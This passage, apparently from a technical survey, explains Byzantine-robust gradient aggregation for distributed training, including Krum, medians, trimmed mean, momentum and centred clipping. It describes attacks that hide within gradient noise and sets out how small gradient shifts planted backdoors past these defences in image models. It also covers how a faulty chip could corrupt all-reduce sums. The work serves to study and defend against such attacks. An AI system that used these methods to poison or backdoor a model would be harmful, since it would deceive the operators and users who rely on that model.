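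The condition also fails near the end of training, when the true gradient becomes small. The theorem therefore shows only that Krum reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat. Inside that region, attackers can use the noise to bias which gradient Krum selects.

Yin and colleagues asked a different question: how close can a robust method get to the best parameters when the data is limited? In their set-up, each of n workers holds b examples from the same source and computes a gradient over all of them at every step. Let α = f/n be the Byzantine fraction. For a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, the final error is of the following order, leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of the number of parameters:

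Trimmed mean: α/√b + 1/√(nb)

Coordinate-wise median: α/√b + 1/√(nb) + 1/b

The term 1/√(nb) is the ordinary error from having only nb examples, and it would remain if every worker were honest.

The term α/√b is the error caused by the Byzantine workers. One worker's gradient has noise of about 1/√b, and Byzantine workers can shift the result by roughly that amount times their share of the cluster. Adding workers does not reduce this term if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. It is the larger of the first two terms when f exceeds √n, which is 10 in a cluster of 100 workers.

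The last term, 1/b, affects only the median. When gradient values have a long tail on one side, their median differs from their mean. Averaging over more examples makes each worker's gradient more symmetrical, so this bias shrinks as b grows.

With 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples per worker, the three terms are 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the median's bias, the third term, hardly matters. With only 25 examples per worker, the terms are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and the bias is the largest source of error.

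Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the order of the first two terms. The trimmed mean therefore achieves the best possible order, and so does the median when each worker has at least about as many examples as there are workers. An earlier method by Chen, Su and Xu, based on the geometric median, has an error term of √α/√b in place of α/√b, which is ten times larger when 1% of workers are Byzantine. However, the trimmed mean has stricter requirements than the median. Extreme gradient values must be very rare, and the operator needs an upper limit on f.

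These theorems give no useful guarantee for large language models. The median's guarantee requires, among other things, that √(d/n) be less than one half, and a logarithmic factor makes the condition stricter. With a billion parameters (d) and 100 workers (n), √(d/n) is about 3,000. The trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to d. Yin and colleagues leave a better dependence on dimension to future work.

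### The robustness coefficient

A newer definition of robustness removes the number of parameters from the guarantee. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F − V̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖², summed over i in S

where V̄ is the average of the group. The group S stands for the honest workers. The definition has to hold for every possible group because the server does not know which workers are honest. The smallest κ that works is the worst-case ratio of squared error to honest variance that Bareilles and colleagues use.

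In the seven-worker example, the honest variance is 0.0344. The squared error divided by this variance is 0.74 for the median, 0.47 for the trimmed mean, 0.05 for Krum and about 6,900 for plain averaging. The lower limit on κ, f/(n − 2f), is 0.67 here. Krum and the trimmed mean are below this limit in the example, but κ describes the worst possible inputs, and other inputs would give both rules a larger error.

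Allouah and colleagues derived κ for several rules, up to constant factors. These are the values for 100 workers with f = 10:

| Rule | Form of κ | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---:|
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.14 |
| Krum | (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 1.13 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | (n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 1.27 |

As f falls towards zero, so does the trimmed mean's κ, but κ for Krum and the medians stays near 1. Even with very few Byzantine workers, Krum and the medians can therefore be off by about as much as one honest gradient typically differs from the average.

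The constant factors matter too. Bareilles and colleagues calculated tighter bounds for Krum and the first bounds for Multi-Krum under this definition. With 100 workers and f = 10, Krum's coefficient is between 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's is between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages 90 gradients. Because the ranges overlap, they do not prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case, but they are consistent with its better results in practice.

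Bareilles and colleagues describe this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already proved a bound for a slightly modified version of Multi-Krum, using a different measure. The exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians are still unknown.

A bound on κ leads directly to a bound on training. Let G² be an upper limit on the variance between honest workers' gradients, each computed over all of that worker's data. Allouah and colleagues proved that after T steps of robust gradient descent,

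‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T

where the left side is the squared norm of the honest workers' average gradient at the selected parameters. L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. More training shrinks the second term but leaves the first. Only a smaller κ, or honest workers that agree more closely, can reduce it.

Allouah and colleagues also introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, a step that improves weaker rules. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients nearest to it, itself included. In the example, each honest value becomes 1.14, while 50 and 60 both become 22.76. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return 1.14. In general, mixing reduces κ for Krum and the medians to the order of f/n, but it requires computing distances between all pairs of workers'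 gradients.

### Workers with different data

The limit of one half on the Byzantine fraction assumes that the disagreement between honest workers stays bounded. *Robust Distributed Learning* allows that disagreement to grow with the gradient itself:

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

Here gᵢ is the gradient over all of worker i's data, and ḡ is the average of these gradients over the honest workers. G measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ when ḡ is zero, and B measures how fast that difference grows with the size of ḡ.

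To see why B is necessary, suppose there are two honest workers, one whose gradient is θ, the value of the parameter, and one whose gradient is always zero. Their average is θ/2 and their variance is θ²/4. No fixed G bounds that variance for every θ, but with G = 0 and B = 1 the bound holds with equality.

With this kind of disagreement, a robust method can give a useful guarantee only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

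When B = 0, this is the usual limit of one half. It falls to one third when B = 1 and to one eleventh when B = 3.

The proof uses three groups of workers. One group of f workers has its lowest loss at zero, another group of f has its lowest loss at a distant point z, and the remaining workers have a nearly flat loss. Either of the first two groups could be Byzantine, and the server cannot tell which. If B is large enough for the given f/n, the remaining workers' loss can be as flat as the proof requires, and z can be arbitrarily far away. Any parameters the method returns will then be very wrong in at least one of the two cases.

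This matters less for a cluster with one operator, where replicas normally draw from one shuffled dataset and so have the same expected gradient. G and B are then both zero in principle, and the limit returns to one half. If each replica holds a fixed random share of the data instead, the expected gradients differ slightly, but the difference shrinks as the shares grow.

Shuffling would not help if the operator gave each replica a different language or subject. Shuffling also does not remove the gradient noise at each step, which some defences try to reduce by averaging each worker's gradients over many steps.

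### Early experiments

The first experiments used small models and simple attacks. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The Byzantine workers trained on reversed labels, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. Their gradients were wrong but normal in size. The table shows the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Workers | Byzantine | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
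|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 40 | 2 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 1 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

The robust rules recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the convolutional network still finished 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points below its accuracy without an attack. Reversing the labels was also a weak test, because the bad workers did not adapt their behavior to the rule.

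*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard et al., 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, presents Krum as the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed SGD. The reviews that NIPS published with it raise doubts about the experiments. One reviewer pointed out that the two datasets, MNIST and a collection of emails, have 60,000 and 4,601 examples, so neither needed distributed training. Honest workers used batches of just three examples.

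The same reviewer objected that Krum did much worse than averaging when no workers were Byzantine and became useful only when about a third were. Another reviewer noted that the Multi-Krum test set m to the exact number of honest workers, which an operator would not know. These experiments are useful early demonstrations but poor evidence about today's clusters.

### What the rules discard when every worker is honest

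An operator worried about Byzantine workers will run a robust rule at every step, including the many when every gradient is correct. Suppose 100 honest workers have independent, normally distributed noise, and the operator has set f = 10. The last column of the table gives the number of workers whose plain average would be as noisy as the rule's output.

| Rule | Largest f with 8 workers | Arithmetic | Equivalent workers out of 100 |
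|---|---:|---|---:|
| Mean | 0 | nd | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | about nd log n | 94 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 2 | about n²d | about 90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3 | about nd log n | 64 |
| Bulyan | 1 | at least n²d | fewer than 78 |
| Krum | 2 | about n²d | about 1 |
| Geometric median | 3 | about nd per round | close to 100 |

Krum is the most wasteful because it discards 99 of the 100 gradients. The geometric median does well because, with very many parameters, all the honest gradients are about equally far from the centre and so get nearly equal weight. The figures for Krum and Multi-Krum also assume many parameters, so a low score is little guide to the error in any particular parameter.

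Extra noise slows training but does not push it in a consistent direction. Skewed data is a more serious problem. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, a distribution has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, so a median rule would underestimate the gradient at every step, and adding more workers would not correct it.

The effect appeared in an MNIST experiment without any Byzantine workers. Each digit class was half as common as the one before it, and the shuffled data was divided among 16 workers that each processed one image at a time. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all stopped at about 75% accuracy because the models had learned only the two most common classes, which made up 75% of the data. Gradients from the rarer classes looked like outliers, so the rules ignored them.

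The trimmed mean did not hit this ceiling, and neither did centred clipping, a rule that Karimireddy and colleagues introduced to limit how far any worker can pull the result. But trimming is not always safe for rare data, because its effect depends on how many values the operator drops.

Suppose 16 honest replicas train a language model, and a rare word appears in only three replicas' shares of the current batch. Those three return a gradient of 0.8 for a parameter connected with the word, and the other 13 return zero. The average is 0.15. The trimmed mean, dropping the two highest and two lowest values, is about 0.07. The median is zero, as it is whenever fewer than half of the replicas have the word in their data. If only two replicas have it, the trimmed mean is zero as well.

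Large batches make this less common. The MNIST test used one image per worker, which is an extreme case. If eight replicas share a batch of 4 million tokens, each processes 500,000, and a token will be absent from most replicas only if it occurs less than about once in 700,000 tokens. Karimireddy and colleagues expect median-type rules to be adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, but they advise caution with language tasks, where gradient values often have long tails. Rare facts and unusual languages may depend on gradients that only a few replicas compute at any one step, and a rule that compares values alone cannot distinguish those gradients from errors.

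## Attacks that hide within normal gradient noise, and defences that use momentum

A rule that compares gradients can reject only those that look unusual, and honest gradients vary a lot. The most effective attacks on robust rules stay within that normal variation and add a small error in the same direction at every step. The best defences compare workers over many steps instead of one.

### Small errors in many parameters

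An error of ε in each of d parameters gives an error vector of length ε√d. With a million parameters, an error of 0.001 in each gives a length of 1. The noise in honest gradients adds up in the same way, so a distance-based rule has to accept errors of length about σ√d, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter. An error of that length can pass even if it falls entirely on one parameter.

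In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) demonstrated this weakness in Krum and a geometric-median rule, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Training can still converge under this attack, but to a useless model. They designed Bulyan in response, which lowers the largest possible error in any one parameter by a factor of about √d, to roughly that parameter's normal variation.

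But Bulyan does not limit how many parameters can contain such an error. If an attacker shifts all d parameters by σ, the error vector again has length σ√d, even though no single value looks unusual.

### Shifting every parameter slightly

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this into an attack. All the Byzantine workers send the same vector, whose value for parameter k is

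μₖ + z · σₖ

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for that parameter, and z is a small number, positive or negative. The attackers don't need to see the honest gradients, because they can estimate μₖ and σₖ from the gradients their own workers compute on ordinary training data.

To control the median, the attackers need some honest workers to report values even further out than theirs. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, two such honest workers complete a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues therefore set z to 1.75 standard deviations, which 2 in 50 normally distributed values would exceed. Suppose the honest slopes for a parameter average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The attackers send 0.10 − 1.75 × 0.20 = −0.25. If two honest workers report something lower, the median is −0.25 and the parameter moves the wrong way.

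The calculation slightly overestimates the shift available to attackers, because only 26 of the 50 workers are honest. On average, only about one of those 26 would lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations, and z would have to fall to about 1.4 for two to lie beyond it. The experiments used shifts of at most 1.5 standard deviations.

Krum is easier to fool. Suppose one of eight replicas is Byzantine, the attacker knows the honest mean, and honest noise is independent with the same σ in every parameter. Two honest gradients are then a squared distance of about 2dσ² apart, but the attacker's vector is only (1 + z²)dσ² from each of them. Krum scores each gradient on its five nearest neighbours:

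Attacker's score: (5 + 5z²) · dσ²

Honest score: (9 + z²) · dσ²

The attacker has the lower score whenever z is between −1 and 1. With z = 0.9, the attacker scores 9.05dσ² and an honest worker scores 9.81dσ², so Krum would select the Byzantine gradient at every step. That gradient is closer to the honest mean than a typical honest one, but honest errors point in random directions and largely cancel over many steps, while the attacker's add up. The coordinate-wise median would do better here, since one attacker among eight can shift it by only about 0.18σ.

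Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers, using an MNIST network with about 80,000 parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with about a million. The workers sent updated parameters instead of gradients, which doesn't change how the rules operate. In the main CIFAR-10 test, 20% of the workers were Byzantine and z was 1. Accuracy without an attack was 59.6%.

| Rule | Accuracy lost, relative to 59.6% | Remaining accuracy, approx. |
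|---|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The accuracy losses must be relative, because Krum's loss would otherwise exceed the starting accuracy. The test used a version of the trimmed mean that keeps the values nearest the median.

Plain averaging did best because the honest workers dilute the shift, which does not happen with Krum. When Baruch and colleagues made every worker shift its values by one standard deviation, with no defence, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 20.9%. Krum's accuracy fell to about the same level with only a fifth of the workers Byzantine, which suggests that it was selecting the attackers' vector most of the time. Even with 5% of workers Byzantine, Krum lost a third of its accuracy. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage can keep all the Byzantine vectors while discarding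 honest ones, which nearly doubles the attackers' share before the second stage.

None of this makes averaging safe, since one attacker could still send a huge vector while the others send small shifts.

### Reversing the direction of the update

Xie and colleagues attacked the direction of the update. A small step lowers the loss only if the aggregation rule's output points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, meaning that their inner product is positive. Most guarantees limit only the distance between the output and the honest mean. Late in training, the true gradient may be shorter than the distance allowed, so the output can satisfy the guarantee and still have a negative inner product with the true gradient.

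In this attack, called inner-product manipulation, every Byzantine worker sends

−ε · (average of the honest gradients)

with ε greater than zero. A large ε works best against the median. If three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their mean is 0.1. Two attackers who send −4 and −2 make −0.1 the median, which has the wrong sign.

The attackers need a small ε against Krum. Suppose six honest workers report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker has two neighbours at distance zero, which lowers its score to 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1. The plain average would be 0.11, about half the correct size but in the right direction.

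Xie and colleagues proved that the median is vulnerable in the worst case, when honest workers outnumber Byzantine ones by one. With 13 honest workers and 12 Byzantine ones, their proof applies once every true slope is smaller than about 0.29 times its noise. This condition becomes easier to meet as training converges, because the slopes shrink.

Their experiments used 25 workers and a five-layer image network on CIFAR-10, and the attack began after training had made some progress. With 12 Byzantine workers, training with the median failed for positive ε. It also stalled when ε was zero, where the attackers sent only zeros. Zeros were the most common wrong value in the GPU faults that Tung and colleagues simulated, although independent defects would be unlikely to produce them on 12 of 25 workers at once. With 11 Byzantine workers, Krum failed when ε was 1 or less but withstood an ε of 10.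 The original Krum experiments had included a similar attack, but they made the reversed vector very long, which Krum handles well.

### Why a rule needs memory

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no method that ignores which worker sent which gradient can avoid these failures. These methods include Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both medians.

An example with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, and a single parameter shows why. In the first situation, every worker reports honestly, including the Byzantine ones, and each worker's slope is 1 for a tenth of batches and 0 for the rest, so the true slope is 0.1. In the second, honest workers always report 0, so the true slope is 0, but the Byzantine workers together send about ten 1s at each step. They vary the number at random to match the first situation, where more than 20 workers would almost never report 1 in the same step.

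The server receives the same mix of values in both situations, so its average error must be at least 0.05 in one of them, whatever it returns. Further training does not help. A record of which worker sent each value would distinguish the two situations, because the 1s come from all 100 workers over time in the first and always from the same 20 in the second.

The theorem concerns a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. However long training runs, some problem exists on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of the order of

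(f/n) · (variance of the gradient noise) / (curvature of the bowl)

The theorem requires the number of Byzantine workers, f, to be at least 4(1 + ln t) for t steps, which is about 50 workers for 100,000 steps. So it does not strictly cover a cluster with eight replicas, although the Krum calculation above shows the same weakness there.

Memory helps only if the Byzantine workers stay the same. If a different group can be Byzantine at each step, as Xie and colleagues assume, methods with memory face the same limit as those without it. A compromised chip normally stays compromised, which favours the defender. But operators replace servers and rearrange jobs after failures, so a useful record would have to be tied to the hardware rather than to its position in the job.

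### Worker momentum

The memory that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is a running average of each worker's own gradients, called worker momentum. Each step works as follows:

1. Worker i computes a gradient gᵢ on its batch.
2. It updates its running average: mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ
3. It sends mᵢ to the server instead of gᵢ.
4. The server applies a robust rule to m₁, …, mₙ and uses the result to update the parameters.

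The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the running average reaches. At β = 0.9 it covers roughly the last 10 gradients, and at β = 0.99 roughly the last 100. Many optimizers already keep a running average, but they compute it after combining the workers' gradients. The order makes no difference with plain averaging, but with a robust rule each worker's running average has to be computed first, so that the noise shrinks before the rule compares the workers.

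If a worker's noise is independent from step to step and the true gradient hardly changes, momentum reduces the honest standard deviation from σ to

σ · √((1 − β)/(1 + β))

The standard deviation of an honest worker's momentum is 0.23σ at β = 0.9 and 0.07σ at β = 0.99. Momentum does not shrink a constant shift of σ, so the shift goes from one honest standard deviation to about 4 in the first case and 14 in the second. The attackers can make their shift smaller to stay hidden, but then it does less damage.

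A larger β gives more weight to older gradients, which were computed at earlier parameter values. If the parameters move quickly, the momentum average goes out of date, so the convergence proof pairs a larger β with a smaller learning rate.

The proof works with any rule whose squared error is at most a constant times f/n times the mean squared distance between honest vectors. After T steps, and leaving out constants, the average squared norm of the true gradient is at most of the order of

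√( (noise variance / T) · (1/n + f/n) )

This bound falls towards zero as training continues, which no method without memory can guarantee. Byzantine workers still slow training. With 100 workers, a single Byzantine one doubles the term in the second bracket from 0.01 to 0.02, so reaching the same bound takes about twice as many steps. With ten Byzantine workers, it takes about eleven times as many steps as with none. The proof assumes that all honest workers draw on the same data.

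### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues designed centred clipping to go with worker momentum. The server starts from a guess v, normally its result from the previous step, and measures how far each worker's vector is from v. If the difference is longer than a chosen radius τ, the server shortens it to τ but keeps its direction. It then adds the average of these differences to v:

v ← v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

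In the earlier seven-worker example, the honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4, and the Byzantine values are 50 and 60. If the previous result is 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the honest differences are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the server cuts both Byzantine differences to 0.5. The average difference is 1.7/7 ≈ 0.24, so the new result is 1.24, compared with an honest mean of 1.14. However large the Byzantine values are, f attackers can move the result by at most fτ/n in one round, which is 0.14 here.

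A bad starting guess takes more rounds to correct. Starting from v = 0, the server would need three rounds to reach 1.24. Momentum usually changes little between consecutive training steps, so one round per step is often enough.

The formal guarantee is weak. If at most 10% of workers are Byzantine, the expected squared error after l rounds is at most

3 · (9.7f/n)ˡ · (starting squared error) + 4000 · (f/n) · ρ²

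where ρ² bounds the mean squared distance between two honest vectors. With 10% Byzantine workers, the last term is 400ρ², which permits an error 20 times as long as ρ itself. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. One Byzantine replica out of eight is already 12.5%, so the theorem does not cover a cluster of that size at all.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image network with about 270,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five workers were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 were in the Xie inner-product attack. Without momentum, the Baruch attack significantly reduced accuracy under every robust rule they tried, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved all the rules. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test, and against both the Baruch and Xie attacks it came very close to the accuracy of training without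 attackers. Each worker used batches of only 32 images, which makes gradients noisier and corrupted ones easier to hide.

### Averaging before the rule

Momentum reduces the noise in each worker's gradients, but it cannot remove lasting differences between workers that hold different data. Two other methods address these differences by mixing gradients before they are aggregated.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) divides the workers at random into buckets of s workers. The server averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. This divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. But one Byzantine worker corrupts its bucket's average, so the Byzantine fraction can rise by a factor of s. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and s = 4, up to 10 of the 25 buckets could be bad. With eight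 replicas and one attacker, buckets of two leave one bad input out of four, which violates Krum's requirement that n exceed 2f + 2.

Bucketing improves the robustness coefficient κ on average over the random groupings. With suitably sized buckets, the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median falls to the order of f/n times the honest spread. The bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of d, so the bound is useless for large models. In practice, though, the coordinate-wise median often beat Krum.

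Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing's guarantee holds only on average over random groupings, so it can fail at individual steps. If four honest workers report 0, 0, 1 and 1, buckets of two will pair equal values one time in three, and the bucket averages will be 0 and 1, as far apart as before. Attackers who can see the grouping could do the most damage at those steps. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues propose instead, involves no random draw, so its improvement in κ holds even in the worst case. It was also consistently closer to the true average in their experiments. However, bucketing takes less computation because it needs no distances between gradients.

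Bucketing matters most against an attack called mimic, in which all the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker. Nothing they send is wrong, so no filter can identify it, but that worker's data gets too much weight. In an MNIST test with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the accuracies (%) were as follows:

| Rule | Shuffled data | Data divided by digit | Divided by digit, with buckets of two |
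|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The attack did little harm when the data was shuffled, as it normally is in a data centre. An operator with one shuffled dataset therefore needs bucketing less than momentum.

Some of the remaining damage is unavoidable when workers hold different data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in the same work that no method can guarantee a squared gradient norm below the order of f/n times the variance between workers. This limit does not apply when a model is large enough to fit every worker's data at once, because honest gradients then all approach zero and an attacker's gradient stands out.

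### Defences from 2023 to 2026

Defences with stronger theoretical guarantees can still fail in practice. In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) attacked practical versions of aggregation rules whose error bounds do not grow with the number of parameters. The attack almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0,L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) introduces Byz-NSGDM, one of several newer methods that build on momentum and mixing. It combines momentum with nearest-neighbour mixing and normalises the update, so that only the update's direction depends on the gradients. The proof allows the loss surface to curve more sharply where the gradient is large, which the usual proofs rule out. The bound on the gradient norm shrinks with the fourth root of the number of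 steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. It stops shrinking at a floor that depends on κ and on the differences between workers. The experiments used MNIST and artificial problems.

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of memory. The server keeps its recent updates, finds the main directions in which training has been moving, and runs Krum on those directions only. In CIFAR-10 tests with very uneven data, this helped against some attacks, but it gave no consistent advantage against one that, like the Baruch attack, shifts values by a multiple of the spread among honest workers' values. The paper also describes an attack that targets the server's memory by gradually moving the stored history in a harmful direction.

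In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (ICLR 2026), Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues tested centred clipping on a three-layer network trained on MNIST and a four-layer one trained on CIFAR-10, with 200 workers holding different data. Centred clipping got worse as the share of attackers grew, and in some tests training diverged, with or without bucketing. These results do not contradict the theorem, because up to 40% of the workers were Byzantine and the theorem only covers up to 10%. The paper's method learns a weight for each worker during training and sets some weights to zero. It remained stable, and against the Baruch attack it performed about as well as the best existing rules.

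At the AAAI conference the same year, *Bant*, by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, dropped the assumption that most workers are honest. The server holds a small set of trusted data and checks how much each worker's gradient would lower the loss on it. It gives more weight to workers whose gradients help, and smooths these weights over time. The tests used an image network with about 11 million parameters (ResNet-18), a similar network for heart recordings, and a transformer that ranks search results.

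In one of the heart-recording tests, two of five hospitals used the Baruch attack. The table gives the F1 score for detecting one heart condition. This score combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | F1 under attack |
|---|---:|
| Centred clipping | 0.15 |
| Centred clipping with bucketing | 0.59 |
| Centred clipping with nearest-neighbour mixing | 0.59 |
| Bant | 0.77 |

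Ordinary training without an attack scored 0.81. When four of the five hospitals used the inner-product attack, Bant scored 0.68, while centred clipping scored at most 0.12, even with bucketing or mixing.

Trusted data is hard to obtain when hospitals or phone users keep their records private. Obtaining it should be much easier for a company that trains a language model on its own dataset. At each step, the server would have to evaluate the model on a small sample once per replica, which is only eight evaluations for a cluster with eight replicas.

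### Planted behaviour

An attacker may want to plant a backdoor in the model rather than ruin it. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a patch of bright pixels in the corner of an image. The model works normally on all other inputs.

The convergence theorems do not rule out backdoors. They bound the gradient of the average loss on the honest workers' data, which need not contain the trigger. Two models can have the same loss and gradient on all of that data and still respond differently to the trigger.

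Baruch and colleagues showed that small shifts in the gradients are enough to plant a backdoor. About 24% of their 51 workers were Byzantine, and these workers kept their changes well within the variation among honest workers. The backdoor trigger worked on at least 99.9% of MNIST test images and on 81% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images when the defence was the trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by 4 to 8 points on CIFAR-10. An operator training a new model might not notice the CIFAR-10 drop, because there would be no earlier result to compare it with.

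This attack worked less well against plain averaging, with success rates of 37% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10. But when the attackers used larger changes on MNIST, the trigger worked every time under averaging too.

These experiments came before centred clipping and the proof for worker momentum. Momentum should shrink the shift an attacker can hide, but not to zero. A repeated shift of 0.2σ would still be within one standard deviation of the honest workers' momentum at β = 0.9, but nearly three standard deviations at β = 0.99. In their work on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as an open problem and limit their claims to the model's overall accuracy.

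Defences that look for harmful directions have a similar gap. Tripathi and colleagues note that a backdoor gradient points in a direction that improves the model's answers on the attacker's examples, so it may look like ordinary learning. Bant's test on trusted data would probably miss it too, unless that data included the trigger. Parsa and colleagues tested a backdoor attack, but they measured test accuracy and how many attackers the method identified, neither of which directly shows whether the trigger still worked in the finished model.

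## Running a robust rule on a large cluster

Most of the theory assumes that one trusted server receives every worker's gradient separately. For a large language model, that server would be a bottleneck. In 32-bit form, a gradient for 405 billion parameters takes 1.62 terabytes, so 128 replicas would send the server about 207 terabytes at every step. Sending that much data over a 400-gigabit-per-second link would take more than an hour. Clusters instead use all-reduce, which divides the work among the chips but sums the gradients as they are passed between them.

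### How all-reduce mixes the gradients

Ring all-reduce is a common version, although it needs the fast, reliable network of a dedicated cluster, as Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues point out in *Moshpit SGD*. Suppose four chips, A, B, C and D, form a ring, and each has cut its gradient into four chunks. The first half of the operation, reduce-scatter, takes three rounds:

1. A sends its chunk 1 to B, B sends its chunk 2 to C, C sends its chunk 3 to D, and D sends its chunk 4 to A. Each chip adds its own values to the chunk it receives.
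2. Each chip passes the partial sum it has just made to the next chip, which adds its own values.
3. The chips do this once more. D now holds the total for chunk 1, A for chunk 2, B for chunk 3 and C for chunk 4.

The second half, all-gather, sends the finished totals around the ring in three more rounds, until every chip has all four. With n chips, each chip sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradient in total, which is less than twice the gradient's size however many chips take part.

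For one parameter in chunk 1, the four chips have slopes of 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The partial sums are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2, and D adds its own 0.4 to get 1.6, an average of 0.4. D cannot take a median or drop an outlier because it receives only the 1.2, which could be the sum of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 or of 5.0, −4.0 and 0.2. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes the same problem for engineers looking for a faulty chip, who cannot tell from a corrupted all-reduce result which chip contributed the wrong value. Switches that add gradients inside the network also hide the individual values.

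A bad chip can still alter the sum after the gradients have been filtered. Chip C could submit an ordinary-looking gradient, pass the filter, and then send −8.8 to D instead of 1.2, which would make the average −2.1 instead of 0.4. A chip could also change a finished total during the all-gather. Chips further round the ring would then update their parameters differently from the rest, and the replicas would no longer be identical.

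### One slice per chip

A different kind of all-reduce keeps the contributions separate until the last moment:

1. Each of the n chips cuts its gradient into n slices.
2. Chip 1 collects slice 1 from every chip, chip 2 collects slice 2, and so on.
3. Each chip applies the robust rule to its n copies of one slice.
4. Each chip sends its result to all the others.

When step 3 uses plain averaging, this procedure is called butterfly all-reduce. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) replaces the averaging with a robust rule and builds a complete training method around it.

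The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean give exactly the same result by slices as on a single server, because they treat each parameter separately. Krum needs distances between whole gradients, but squared distances add up over slices:

‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² = sum over all slices s of ‖Vᵢ[s] − Vⱼ[s]‖²

Each chip can compute the distances within its own slice, and the chips can then add these partial distances together. With 128 replicas there are 8,128 pairs, so each chip shares only 8,128 extra numbers. All the chips then select the same replica. However, one bad chip could exclude an honest replica by reporting a huge partial distance for it.

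Running Krum separately on each slice would avoid the exchange, but it would be a different rule, because it might take one slice from replica 5 and the next from replica 90. Gorbunov and colleagues do treat each slice separately, using centred clipping, which limits how far any worker can pull the result. This makes errors concentrated in a few parameters easier to catch. In a whole gradient with 405 billion entries, an error of about 640,000 standard deviations in one parameter could be hidden by the total noise. If 16,384 chips each checked a separate slice, the limit would be about 5,000 standard deviations.

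### A calculation for 405 billion parameters

The figures in this subsection are calculated, not measured. Wang lists Llama 3 405B's configuration as 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 replicas, on 16,384 GPUs. Each replica therefore uses 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs. If the parameters are divided evenly among them, each GPU holds about 3.2 billion gradient values, or 12.7 GB in 32-bit form.

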